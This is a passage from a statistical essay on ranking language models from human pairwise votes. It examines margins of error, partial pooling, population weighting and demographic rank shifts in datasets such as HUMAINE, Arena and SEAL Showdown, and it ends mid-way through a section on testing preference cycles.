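Identifiers also matter for the margin of error. Suppose each annotator judges the same pair of models five times, on different prompts, and the correlation between one person's votes is 0.3. The variance of the result is then larger than it would be for independent votes by a factor of

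$$1 + (5 - 1) \times 0.3 = 2.2,$$

so 780 votes carry only as much information as about 355 votes from different people. An analyst who can't link the votes will report an interval that is too narrow.

HUMAINE participants could take part once for each group they belonged to, so a Hispanic Democrat aged 18 to 34 could enter three tournaments. Participants could also return in later rounds of data collection. If the data include participant identifiers, an analyst can estimate uncertainty by resampling participants, each with all their votes, instead of individual votes.

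### How many votes a group needs

Suppose the true win rate of A against B in one group is 55%, and the analyst wants to show that it isn't 50%. A common standard is a test with a 5% error rate and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The number of decisive votes required is roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 780.$$

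The 1.96 comes from the error rate and the 0.84 from the power. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. A true win rate of 60% would take about 190 votes to detect, and one of 52% about 4,900. If a tenth of votes are ties, the group needs about 870 votes to get 780 decisive ones.

Showing that two groups differ from each other takes more votes, because both results are uncertain. If A wins 55% of the votes in one group and 50% in the other, the analyst needs about 1,560 decisive votes from each group.

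These numbers apply to a single pair. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so 780 votes on each would total about 82,000 for every group. Existing data sets fall far short of this, even after Khalaf and colleagues limited them to the models with enough votes (15 in HUMAINE and 23 in Arena). The last two columns below assume that the votes are spread evenly over the pairs and that the models are closely matched.

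| Group | Pairs | Votes | Votes per pair | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE, largest ethnic group | 105 | 14,266 | 136 | 4 points |
| HUMAINE, smallest ethnic group | 105 | 1,392 | 13 | 14 points |
| Arena, English prompts | 253 | 26,172 | 103 | 5 points |
| Arena, Chinese prompts | 253 | 2,565 | 10 | 16 points |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. In HUMAINE's smallest ethnic group, an observed win rate of 60% on one pair of models is therefore compatible with a true win rate from about 33% to 87%.

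Khalaf and colleagues list the Arena pairs on which language groups disagree most. Gemini 2.0 Flash against Claude Opus 4 is at the top of the list. Votes on Chinese, Polish and Russian prompts favoured Gemini and those on English prompts favoured Claude, but only five of the votes came from Chinese prompts. If Gemini's true win rate on Chinese prompts were 40%, it would still win a majority of five votes about 32% of the time.

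Estimating a group's overall ranking takes fewer votes than estimating the margins between individual pairs of models. With 1,392 votes on 15 models, each model takes part in about 186 votes, so the standard error of its average win rate is under 4 points. The Bradley-Terry model gains precision in a similar way, by using every vote to estimate a small number of scores, but it assumes that the group's preferences contain no cycle. Checking for a cycle requires the pairwise margins, which are the least precise results in the data.

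### Separate fits and partial pooling

The most direct way to rank models for each group is to fit the Bradley-Terry model to that group's votes alone. This works well for large groups. Moondra and colleagues used it for every group with at least 50 votes, but their data covered 52 models, and linking 52 models through direct comparisons takes at least 51 votes. With fewer votes, the models split into clusters that were never compared with each other, so the votes contain no information about which cluster is better.

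Moondra and colleagues give an example from Italian prompts for creative writing. A version of Llama 4 beat a version of GPT-4.1, and OpenAI's o3 beat a version of Amazon's Nova, but neither of the first two models was compared with either of the others. The fit still ranked all four, with Llama first and GPT-4.1 last. Small groups also produce extreme scores, because a model that wins all its votes has no finite maximum-likelihood score. Moondra and colleagues measured how well each group's ranking predicted the same votes they had used to fit it. A small group's ranking will do well on that measure even if the group's members have the same preferences as everyone else.

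Separate fits also don't allow a model's scores to be compared across tasks, as *Polyrating* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) explains. Only the differences between scores within each fit matter, so the scores for code and maths have no common zero. A model with 1,300 points for code and 1,340 for maths hasn't necessarily done better in maths.

Partial pooling estimates all the groups together. Dekoninck and colleagues apply it to tasks. Each model $m$ has a base rating and an adjustment for each task:

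$$R^m_{\text{task}} = R^m_{\text{base}} + \beta^m_{\text{task}}.$$

The fit penalizes each adjustment by $(\beta^m_{\text{task}})^2 / 2\sigma^2$, so an adjustment moves away from zero only as far as the votes justify. A small $\sigma$ keeps each model's ratings similar across tasks, and a very large one gives almost the same result as fitting each task separately. When Dekoninck and colleagues extended existing ratings to a new task, this method reduced the cost of collecting 10,000 human votes by up to 77%.

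The penalty also gives the tasks a common zero, because it favours the version of the scores with the smallest adjustments. Scores on different tasks are then comparable only relative to the average model. If every model were worse at maths than at code, we could not tell from pairwise votes, because each vote only compares one model with another.

A single win rate shows how the size of a group matters. Suppose A and B split the overall vote evenly, and the true win rates of different groups typically differ from that by about 5 points. In one group, A wins 9 of 13 votes, or 69%. Partial pooling weights the group's own result by

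$$\frac{5^2}{5^2 + s^2},$$

where $s$ is the standard error in points. With 13 votes, $s$ is about 14 and the weight is 12%, so the estimate is 52%. If the group had cast 780 votes with the same split, the weight would be 89% and the estimate 67%.

Khalaf and colleagues deal with small counts by smoothing, which usually means adding one imaginary win to each side, so that a 5–0 result becomes 6–1. This pulls every result towards an even split, whereas partial pooling pulls it towards what other people chose. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which collected clinicians' judgements on mental healthcare questions, pools across questions instead. It gives each annotator parameters that apply to every question, to avoid overfitting a separate Bradley-Terry model to each question's few judgements.

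Partial pooling gives better estimates on average across groups, but it can be badly wrong about an unusual group. If the 13 voters come from a group that prefers A by 69%, the estimate will stay near indifference until many more of its members vote. Analysts should therefore publish the raw counts next to the pooled estimates, so readers can tell agreement from a lack of votes.

### Weighting the groups to match a population

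Post-stratification combines the groups' results, weighting each by the group's share of the target population. Suppose three age groups vote between models A and B, and the youngest group casts most of the votes.

| Age | A's share against B | Share of votes | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 60% | 60% | 28% |
| 35–54 | 50% | 30% | 34% |
| 55 and over | 42% | 10% | 38% |

A's raw result is 0.6 × 60% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.1 × 42% = 55.2%, so A wins. Weighting by population shares gives 0.28 × 60% + 0.34 × 50% + 0.38 × 42% = 49.8%, which puts B slightly ahead.

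The same votes give a third figure if the ranking should represent the users of a product. If 45% of those users are under 35, 40% are in the middle group and 15% are 55 or over, A wins 53.3%.

Weighting makes the result less precise. Each vote from the oldest group now counts 3.8 times as much as it did in the raw result, and each vote from the youngest counts less than half as much. Only 100 of the 1,000 votes come from people aged 55 and over, and most of the uncertainty in the weighted result comes from them. The 95% interval is about 52% to 58% for the raw result and about 45% to 54% for the weighted one. The weighted interval includes 50%, so the votes don't show whether adults as a whole prefer A, although the raw interval is entirely above 50%. Recruiting more people aged 55 and over would narrow the weighted interval far more than recruiting younger people.

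Post-stratification also requires knowing each group's share of the population. A census supplies this for age groups, but rarely for groups among a company's users or people who write prompts in Polish. When the shares are unknown, an analyst can look for models that do well over a range of possible weights, as Khalaf and colleagues do. Post-stratification also assumes that voters resemble the rest of their group. People over 55 who sign up for online studies may be more comfortable with technology than others their age, and weighting by age won't correct for that.

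*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) applies the same idea by duplicating the judgements of under-represented annotators until the data match the population. This is convenient for software that doesn't accept weights. The copies contain no new information, so an analyst should still calculate the margin of error from the original votes.

### The HUMAINE model

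HUMAINE combines partial pooling and post-stratification in a single fit. Petrova and colleagues start with a skill $\theta_i$ for each AI model $i$. For a given participant they add three adjustments, one each for the person's age, ethnicity and political group:

$$\Delta u_i = u_i^{\text{age}} + u_i^{\text{ethnicity}} + u_i^{\text{politics}}.$$

The advantage of model $i$ over model $j$ for that participant is

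$$\eta = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3}}(\Delta u_i - \Delta u_j).$$

The factor $1/\sqrt{3}$ keeps the combined effect of three traits on the same scale as the effect of one. If a participant didn't report a trait, the adjustment for that trait is zero.

Participants could declare a tie, so the fit predicts three outcomes:

$$\Pr(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}, \quad \Pr(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}, \quad \Pr(j \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{-\eta}}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}.$$

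The tie parameter $\nu$ sets how often people decline to choose. When two models are equally skilled, a $\nu$ of 0.22 means that 10% of votes are ties. Participants judged the models on five questions, including communication style and overall preference. Each question has its own skills, adjustments and $\nu$.

The fit partially pools the groups through a spread $\tau$ shared by all the adjustments for a trait. Each adjustment is a standard normal variable, centred so that the adjustments for one trait average zero across its groups, and then multiplied by $\tau$. Age, ethnicity and politics each have their own $\tau$, and the fit estimates all three from the votes. If older and younger people vote alike, the $\tau$ for age shrinks, which pulls every age adjustment toward zero.

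The fit starts by assuming that $\tau$ is probably small, with an average of 1/12. An adjustment of that size for one model would turn an even match into about 52–48 among decisive votes. Strong evidence can override this assumption, but the fit will shrink weakly supported group differences most of the way to zero.

In the last step, Petrova and colleagues replace the equal average over groups with census shares $w$:

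$$\theta_i^{\text{pop}} = \theta_i + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \sum_{\text{traits}} \sum_{g} w_g \, u_{i,g},$$

where $g$ runs over the groups for each trait. They then work out how many points a model would expect from playing every other model once, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. The fit produces many plausible sets of skills, and the range of points across them gives the margin of error.

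### What the HUMAINE equations leave out

The adjustments add up, so the effect of age is the same for people of every ethnicity and party. This keeps the fit manageable because HUMAINE's traits form 96 combinations (36 in the United States and 60 in Britain), many of which would have too few votes to analyse separately. An additive fit also needs only the census share of each age group, ethnicity and party, not of every combination.

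An additive model can hide a real division. Suppose 69% of young Democrats and older Republicans prefer A to B, while 69% of older Democrats and young Republicans prefer B. If the four sets of people are equally large, young people as a whole are split evenly, and so are older people, Democrats and Republicans. The additive fit would estimate a 50% preference for A in every group and show no disagreement.

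The same tie parameter, $\nu$, applies to all ages, although Petrova and colleagues found that older participants declared more ties. The formula also predicts the most ties between equally good models, while Tang and colleagues found that ties on Arena depend more on the prompt. The equations have no term for the individual, so two votes from one participant count as if they came from two people with the same traits. This can make the intervals too narrow when people take part repeatedly.

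Averaging scores also differs from averaging votes. In the two-group example, C beats A with 54% of the pooled votes. Averaging the two groups' Bradley-Terry scores with the same 40–60 weights instead predicts that A would get 74% of the votes against C, because group 1 is nearly unanimous and its scores are therefore very far apart. The averaged scores rank the models A, B, C, which hides the cycle in the pooled votes.

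The two averages are close when groups differ only slightly, as the HUMAINE fit initially assumes. They can rank different models first when one group has much stronger preferences than another, which is also when cycles are most likely. An analyst can check for this by predicting each group's win rates and then averaging them.

### Annotators who differ in sensitivity

Two people can agree on a ranking and still vote differently. One notices small differences and nearly always picks the better model, while the other picks almost at random. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, include this by giving each annotator $k$ a sensitivity $\theta_k$:

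$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta_k (R_i - R_j)}},$$

where $R_i$ is the score of model $i$. With a score gap of 1, an annotator with a sensitivity of 3 picks the higher-scored model 95% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 0.2 picks it 55% of the time. The method treats annotators with negative sensitivity as anomalous, because they tend to prefer the lower-scored model, and it can exclude them. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) similarly estimates the reliability of each rater together with the quality of each item, and reports more consistent rankings than the standard Bradley-Terry model.

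Am-ELO helps against careless voters, but it treats disagreement as poor judgement. In the two-group example, the groups rank the models in opposite orders, so a single set of scores can describe both only if one group has negative sensitivity. Am-ELO requires all the sensitivities to add up to 1, which determines which group's are negative. Group 1 has 40 of the 100 people, but they are so decisive that their sensitivities outweigh those of the other 60. If everyone votes with the probabilities of their group, the method puts A first and marks the entire majority as anomalous.

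Yu and colleagues allow annotators to differ in preference as well as sensitivity. In their method, Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking, the log-odds that judge $k$ prefers $i$ to $j$ are

$$\gamma_k(\mu_i - \mu_j) + U_k \cdot (V_i - V_j).$$

The consensus score $\mu_i$ is the average of all the judges' scores for item $i$, and $\gamma_k$ is judge $k$'s sensitivity to the consensus. The second term covers the remaining disagreement. $V_i$ is item $i$'s position on one or more further dimensions, such as correctness versus polish, and $U_k$ is how much judge $k$ cares about each one. The method learns these dimensions from the votes. It requires them to be unrelated to the consensus scores, because otherwise the same votes could count as either consensus or disagreement.

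In the coding example, Yu and colleagues give all three judges the same sensitivity. The expert scores answers A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and −1.5, and the two general-purpose judges each score them at −0.5, 1.25 and −0.75. A wins 31% of the pooled votes against B. A method that varies only sensitivity can stretch or reverse the common ranking, but it cannot represent the expert, who swaps A and B while leaving C last. Yu and colleagues' method recovers both the expert's ranking and the consensus.

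The consensus still ranks B, the faulty answer, first because it averages over all the judges on the panel. The general-purpose judges prefer B by a wide margin and the expert prefers A by a narrow one, so A would lead the consensus only if experts made up more than 78% of the panel. Separating the disagreement from the consensus makes it visible, but the organisation still has to decide whose judgement to follow.

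One of Yu and colleagues' simulations involves the same decision. Six of nine simulated judges can assess maths and three can assess code, and the method isn't given the task each vote concerns. Their method ranked model A above model B in 48 of 50 runs, while the ordinary pooled ranking never did. They treat A as the correct winner because it has the higher average score. However, A wins only 49% of the votes, so the pooled ranking was correct about which model the majority preferred.

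On real data, the method predicted held-out votes more accurately than the standard Bradley-Terry model. Its accuracy was 65% against 58% on the Chatbot Arena data set, 76% against 70% on MT-Bench and 70% against 61% on UltraFeedback. On a fourth, private data set, the difference was one point. The judges in all four data sets were AI models, even in the one named after Chatbot Arena, where ten AI judges compared 20 other models. The results therefore show that AI judges have stable and differing preferences, but they don't show how well the method works for people.

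The method would be harder to fit to human volunteers' votes because its main version requires each judge's own comparisons to link all the models. That takes at least 19 votes for 20 models, and many more for a precise estimate. The ten AI judges made nearly 1,000 comparisons each. An analyst could treat each group of humans as a single judge, which solves the shortage of votes but again assumes that everyone in a group shares the same scores.

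## How far model rankings differ between groups

When researchers rank the same models separately for different groups, the rankings usually differ. Some of the difference is due to chance, because dividing the votes leaves fewer for each ranking.

### Rank shifts by age, politics and ethnicity

For HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. Each person held a conversation of at least three turns with two unnamed models, then chose the better one overall. For each trait, the researchers measured disagreement as the average absolute difference between a model's rank in one group and its overall rank.

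| Trait | Number of groups | Average shift in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 6 | 2.8 places |
| Politics | 8 | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 8 | 1.3 places |

Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. It ranked lower among the older group in both countries, which is harder to attribute to chance than a drop in only one. The size of the drop is less certain, because the model's ranks in the two older groups differ by five places, more than the four-place drop between age groups in the United States. Petrova and colleagues chose this model to illustrate the divergence, so its shifts are probably larger than most.

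The top of the ranking was more stable. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall, and it ranked first among older people in both countries. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, an earlier post about the project, covered 27 models and concluded that group differences were too small to fundamentally change the top of the ranking. Lower down, many models were statistically indistinguishable, so a few votes could move a model several places.

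### How much chance alone would shift the ranks

A model's rank can shift even in a group whose members have the same preferences as everyone else. Petrova and colleagues don't report how large such shifts would be or give a margin of error for the averages.

At five questions per comparison, the study's 119,890 judgements come from about 24,000 comparisons, or 1,100 for each of the 22 groups. Each model then takes part in about 79 of a group's comparisons, and the standard error of its average win rate is about 5.6 points. If the models' true average win rates were evenly spaced from 30% to 70%, neighbouring models would be only 1.5 points apart. By a rough calculation, ranking each group from its own votes would then shift models by about three places on average through chance alone. Petrova and colleagues give a higher figure of 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons per group. With 2,200, the average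 shift would still be about two places.

The reported shifts for politics and ethnicity are smaller than this, either because the models were further apart than the calculation assumes or because the ranks come from HUMAINE's partially pooled fit, which removes much of the noise.

The groups were meant to be similar in size, so chance should affect the three traits about equally. If so, chance explains at most 1.3 places, the difference found for ethnicity, and most of the 2.8-place difference for age reflects real disagreement. However, the fit estimated more variation by age, so it shrank the age differences less and kept more of their noise.

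The order of the other two traits, ethnicity and politics, is uncertain. Prolific described disagreement between ethnic groups as moderate and between political groups as low, but the later figures show slightly more disagreement between political groups.

An analyst could measure the effect of chance by randomly shuffling the age labels among participants, ranking the models again for each shuffled group, and recording the average shift. Repeating this many times would show how often chance produces a shift of 2.8 places. Prolific has released the votes, so other researchers could run this test.

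Results for smaller groups are even more exposed to chance. Petrova and colleagues used the share of ties as a rough measure to check whether combinations of traits have effects beyond the sum of each trait's effect. The largest difference from that sum was 2.0 percentage points in the United States and 8.5 points in Britain. But one British combination, Black supporters of the party Reform UK, had only 26 observations, which gives a standard error of about 6 points at a tie rate of 12%.

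### Reversals between languages on Arena

Khalaf and colleagues used their 37,109 Arena votes on English, Polish, Russian and Chinese prompts to compare groups on individual pairs of models. For each pair, they calculated how often two groups drawn at random, in proportion to their votes, would prefer opposite models. These are the five highest "reversal rates" among the 253 pairs, with the total number of votes in each language in parentheses:

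| Pair | Reversal rate | Languages preferring the first model | Languages preferring the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Opus 4 | 46.7% | Chinese (5), Polish (17), Russian (10) | English (54) |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 | 45.3% | Chinese (8), Polish (13), Russian (13) | English (64) |
| Mistral Medium, Llama 4 Maverick | 44.3% | English (127) | Chinese (19), Polish (30), Russian (14) |
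| o4 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.9% | English (115) | Chinese (10), Polish (28), Russian (11) |
| Qwen3 30B, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 41.5% | Chinese (10), Polish (20) | English (64), Russian (8) |

A reversal rate of 47% may sound like strong disagreement, but the rate doesn't measure how strongly any group prefers a model. The published figures equal

$$2p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the share of the pair's votes that came from the languages on one side. For Gemini 2.0 Flash against Claude Opus 4, 32 of the 86 votes came from Chinese, Polish and Russian prompts, so $p$ is 37.2% and the rate is 46.7%. The rate would be the same whether each language had split 51–49 or 90–10. It can never exceed 50%, which it reaches when the two sides cast equal numbers of votes.

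English prompts supplied 71% of votes. For a pair of models with that typical mix, the highest possible rate is 41.6%, which occurs when votes on English prompts favor one model and votes in the other three languages favor the other. Four of the five pairs in the table split this way, and most of the five also have an unusually large share of non-English votes.

Chance can easily produce the same division. If two models are equally popular in every language, then one time in eight all three smaller groups will favor the model that the English group doesn't, so about four of 32 evenly matched pairs would show this division.

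These five pairs are also the most extreme of 253, so they are weak evidence about a typical pair. It would be more useful to report the difference between the groups' win rates, with a margin of error. For Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4, the win rates on English prompts and on other prompts would have to differ by about 22 points to exceed the usual 95% margin. These votes are not enough to tell whether speakers of different languages disagree about the two models.

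### How a small tilt can move a model several places

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* extends the project to 51 models, with 50,769 decisive votes from 23,707 people up to June 2026. It estimates that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how individuals judge. Yet DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship model, also Chinese, rank on average three to four places higher in the United States than in Britain, while the Claude Opus and GPT chat models rank three to four places higher in Britain.

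Prolific explains that demographics can be weak predictors for one person and still matter for the average across thousands of people. The 1% figure is based on how people's answers to HUMAINE's different questions relate to each other and how much people wrote in optional comments. These measurements don't directly show which model people chose.

Groups could differ considerably even if demographics explained only 1% of the variance in individual votes. Suppose a model wins 55% of its votes in the United States and 45% in Britain, with equal numbers of votes from each. The variance of a single vote is 0.25, and the difference between countries contributes $0.05^2 = 0.0025$, or 1%. Someone who knew a voter's country could guess the vote correctly 55% of the time, instead of 50%. On Arena's scale, however, the model would be 35 points above an average opponent in the United States and 35 points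 below in Britain. Only 34 points separated first place from fifteenth on Arena's November 2026 text leaderboard.

Near the top of that leaderboard, neighbouring models were about 2.4 points apart on average, so a much smaller difference, such as a gain of 8.5 points, could move a model three or four places. That gain would correspond to winning about 51.2% of votes against an opponent the model had previously tied, a change too small to notice in one person's votes.

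The tilt would also be hard to detect in HUMAINE. With 50,769 votes on 51 models, each model has about 2,000 votes, or 1,000 per country if the countries contributed equally. The standard error of the difference between a model's win rates in the two countries is then about 2.2 percentage points, which is larger than the tilt. Where models have similar scores, chance could therefore produce a three-place gap for a single model. The gap for a family such as DeepSeek's is more convincing if several of its models move in the same direction, but Prolific gives no margin of error for it.

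### Grouping people by how they judge

Besides an overall winner, HUMAINE asks participants which model was better on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust and ethics. Prolific sorted 48,864 decisive votes by how these four answers related to the overall choice:

| Judging style | Share of votes | Relation to the overall choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep | about 42% | All four answers favour the winner, or three do and one is a tie |
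| Focus | about 41% | Some answers favour the winner and the rest are ties |
| Flip | about 17% | At least one answer favours the losing model |

A finer sorting produced about 15 patterns. In the most frequently compared pairs of models, one model's win rate against the other varied by 25 to 40 percentage points between these patterns. Prolific found no difference between demographic groups nearly that large.

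The patterns partly reflect lasting differences between people. Among the 9,681 participants with at least two comparisons, participants repeated the same pattern 2.7 times as often as expected by chance. Demographic traits barely predicted a participant's pattern, and each demographic group's share of any pattern differed from the average by only about one percentage point.

Annotators' judging styles come from the same form as their votes, so an organisation that wanted to recruit by style for this reason would not know a person's style until that person had voted.

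Part of the large swing in win shares may also come from how the styles are defined. Suppose all annotators have identical tastes, model A writes more pleasantly and model B is more accurate. The annotators choose A and mark it as better on communication when accuracy hardly matters, but choose B and mark it as better on task performance when accuracy does matter. A then wins every vote decided by communication and none decided by task performance, even though the annotators don't differ.

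A researcher could avoid this circularity by classifying people from their first few comparisons and using only their later votes for the ranking. That requires many votes per person, and only 2,386 HUMAINE participants had made five or more comparisons. Prolific is instead sending participants follow-up questionnaires about psychology, attitudes to AI and decision-making, to see whether the answers predict judging style better than demographics do. If they do, organisations could recruit people by questionnaire, but they would still need to know how common each style is in the population, which no census records.

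### Regional and age rankings on SEAL Showdown

Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, launched the SEAL Showdown leaderboard in September 2025. The voters are contributors to its Outlier platform, who get free access to a chat app and are occasionally invited to compare two answers. Scale AI knows their country, age, education and language, so it can publish separate rankings for each group.

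Gu (2025), in *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, reports that ChatGPT led in Europe, while ChatGPT and Claude tied for first on the other continents. Gemini also tied for first in Africa and Oceania. ChatGPT led among people aged 30 to 50, tied with Claude among those aged 18 to 30, and tied with Claude and Gemini among those over 50.

These ties depend partly on the number of votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) uses the same rule that Arena uses for a model's best possible rank, so models with overlapping confidence intervals can share first place. Groups with fewer votes have wider intervals, so more models can tie for first in those groups.

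Africa and Oceania are the regions with the fewest users. Suppose people in every region had the same preferences and voted in proportion to their share of users. Overall, GPT-5 Chat scored 1,112.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1,059.8. The intervals around those scores would widen as follows:

| Region | Share of users | Bottom of GPT-5 Chat's interval | Top of Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
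| All regions | 100% | 1,105.3 | 1,068.2 |
| South America | 11.6% | 1,091.2 | 1,084.5 |
| Africa | 8.6% | 1,087.7 | 1,088.4 |
| Oceania | 2.1% | 1,062.2 | 1,117.8 |

The intervals overlap only in Africa and Oceania, the two regions where Gemini shared first place. Sample size could therefore explain Gemini's regional results even if preferences do not differ between regions.

The same calculation doesn't explain ChatGPT's lead in Europe. With Europe's 20.4% of users, it predicts a tie between GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.1, so European users may really have preferred ChatGPT by a wider margin. Gu doesn't give the group vote counts or intervals needed to check this.

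Gemini's tie among people over 50 may also reflect a small sample, since only 7.4% of users are 55 or over. But HUMAINE, whose participants came from a different source, also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did better among older people.

Gu describes the rankings as representative of a global user base, but those users differ greatly from the general population. Scale AI reports that 88.6% of them have a college education and that their median age is 31. An African ranking on SEAL Showdown reflects the votes of Scale AI's contributors in Africa, who may have little in common with most people there.

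### A national ranking without groups

The French government runs compar:IA, a public voting site similar to Arena. The site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, and about 89% of its data is in French (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). The July 2026 release contained 137,293 decisive French votes on 116 models that had each appeared in at least 100 comparisons (*What Wins a Vote?*, 2026).

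The site combines its votes into a single Bradley-Terry ranking. To make voting easy and protect privacy, it doesn't ask users to create an account or give their age, profession, education or region. Analysts therefore can't compare groups of French users or reweight the votes to match the French population.

The site's users are not a cross-section of the public. Schools and universities use the site widely, and Termignon and colleagues expect more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026 through PIX, a national platform for digital skills. If students prefer different models from other users, their arrival could change the ranking even if no model changed, and no one could tell from the published votes whether this had happened.

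Users can also choose which models to compare. In the July release, 19% of the decisive votes came from such comparisons, so the mix of voters may vary from pair to pair. An analyst can reduce this problem by using only the 72% of votes that came from randomly chosen pairs.

The French ranking alone can't show how French speakers differ from other people, because a difference between it and Arena's ranking could also come from the prompts, the dates of the votes or the instructions each site gives its models.

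### Linking ratings to the people who gave them

The PRISM data set includes the personal information that compar:IA lacks. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries held with 21 language models in late 2023. A code links each rating to the participant's other ratings and to a detailed survey of their background and values.

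Kirk and colleagues recruited people to match the British and American populations by age, ethnicity and gender, aiming for at least 300 in each country. For the rest of the world, they set quotas to give each region similar representation. An analyst can therefore rank the same models using only the British sample, only the American sample or a chosen mixture, and compare the results.

Participants began each conversation by rating answers from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Four scores give six pairwise results, all from the same person judging the same prompt. The scores also show how much better one answer seemed than another, although people may use the scale differently.

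PRISM's rankings would now be out of date, and they would apply only to short answers, because the researchers told the models to use no more than 50 words. All participants spoke English, and the sample as a whole still over-represented white, Western and educated people. With 300 people from one country, each model would receive about 300 opening ratings, so closely matched models would still be hard to rank.

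Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and found some statistically significant links between topics and personal traits, although people from many backgrounds wrote about every topic. Participants in HUMAINE also chose their own topics, so some of the gap between younger and older people there may come from the questions they asked.

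## Testing whether a cycle is real

If three models are equally good and chance alone decides which of them wins each pair, there is a one in four chance that the votes will show a majority cycle that doesn't reflect anyone's preferences.

Chance also produces cycles when the models differ slightly. Suppose A is 10 Elo points above B, and B is 10 points above C. The majorities will form a cycle about 21% of the time with 101 votes on each pair, and about 5% of the time with 1,001.

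A leaderboard can show many cycles by chance. Fifteen models form 455 sets of three, and if all fifteen were equally good, about 114 of those sets would show a cycle.

An early example of a cycle in Arena data could easily be due to chance. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) analysed 33,000 Arena conversations covering 20 models. Three of the lower-ranked models formed a cycle: gpt4all-13b-snoozy beat RWKV-4-Raven-14B by 2 votes, RWKV beat chatglm-6b by 20 votes, and chatglm beat gpt4all by 2 votes. Even if RWKV's win was real, chance would complete the cycle about a quarter of the time if the other two pairs were evenly matched. Lanctot and colleagues used the cycle to illustrate a voting method and didn't test whether chance could explain it.

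### Why counting cycles proves little

The statisticians Kendall and Smith devised a standard way to count cycles, which Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, apply to AI judges. If model $i$ beats $s_i$ of the $n$ models, the number of three-model cycles is

$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{s_i}{2}.$$

The formula works because every set of three models without a cycle contains exactly one that beats the other two. Dividing $T$ by its largest possible value and subtracting the result from 1 gives the "coefficient of consistency", which runs from 0 (as many cycles as possible) to 1 (no cycles).

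In the two-group example, where group 1 casts 40% of the votes, each of the three models beats one other. Three models can form at most one cycle, and these do, so the coefficient is 0, the worst score. It would be 0 whether the three wins were 51–49 or 80–20, and whether each pair had 100 votes or 100,000. The coefficient depends only on which model wins each pair, so it can't distinguish a strong cycle from three near-ties.

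A single upset can also add many overlapping cycles to the count. If 15 models are in perfect order except that the last beats the first, that upset creates 13 three-model cycles. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, add that the count doesn't always rise as preferences move further from a consistent ranking.

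In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) developed tests that use the size of the numerical difference recorded in each comparison. They found these tests much better at detecting cyclic preferences than Kendall and Smith's test.

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports cycles in 5–9% of evaluations by AI judges. Such counts measure how often a single judge's choices are inconsistent, not how much people disagree with each other.

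### Adding log odds round a loop

A better test asks whether any set of scores could have produced the votes. It starts with the log odds of each pair. If A wins a share $p$ of the votes against B, the log odds are

$$\ell_{AB} = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds that A beats B equal the difference between their scores, $\xi_A - \xi_B$. In a loop from A to B to C and back to A, each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the log odds add up to zero. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that, conversely, if the log odds add up to zero round every loop in the data, some set of scores fits every pair exactly.

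In the two-group example, the pooled log odds are

$$\ln\frac{53}{47} + \ln\frac{53}{47} + \ln\frac{54.1}{45.9} = 0.120 + 0.120 + 0.165 = 0.405.$$

Within each group, the log odds sum to zero: ln 19 + ln 19 − ln 361 = 0 for group 1, and −ln 3 − ln 3 + ln 9 = 0 for group 2. Pooling the votes averages the groups' percentages rather than their log odds, so the pooled log odds no longer sum to zero.

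A nonzero loop sum doesn't imply a majority cycle. In the first invented example, people under 40 prefer A to B by 80–20, B to C by 60–40 and A to C by 65–35. A beats both B and C, so they have no majority cycle. Yet their loop sum is 1.386 + 0.405 − 0.619, or about 1.17, which is larger than in the two-group example.

The misfit can still matter when there is no cycle. In an example from Xing, A gets about 60% of the votes against B and about 60% against C, while B gets about 88% against C. A is the Condorcet winner, but if each pair has the same number of votes, the Bradley-Terry model ranks B first because of its large win over C.

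### Splitting the log odds into two parts

The Hodge decomposition, named after a result in geometry, splits each pair's log odds into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic remainder. An analyst finds the scores $r$ that minimise

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} n_{ij}\,\bigl(\ell_{ij} - (r_i - r_j)\bigr)^2,$$

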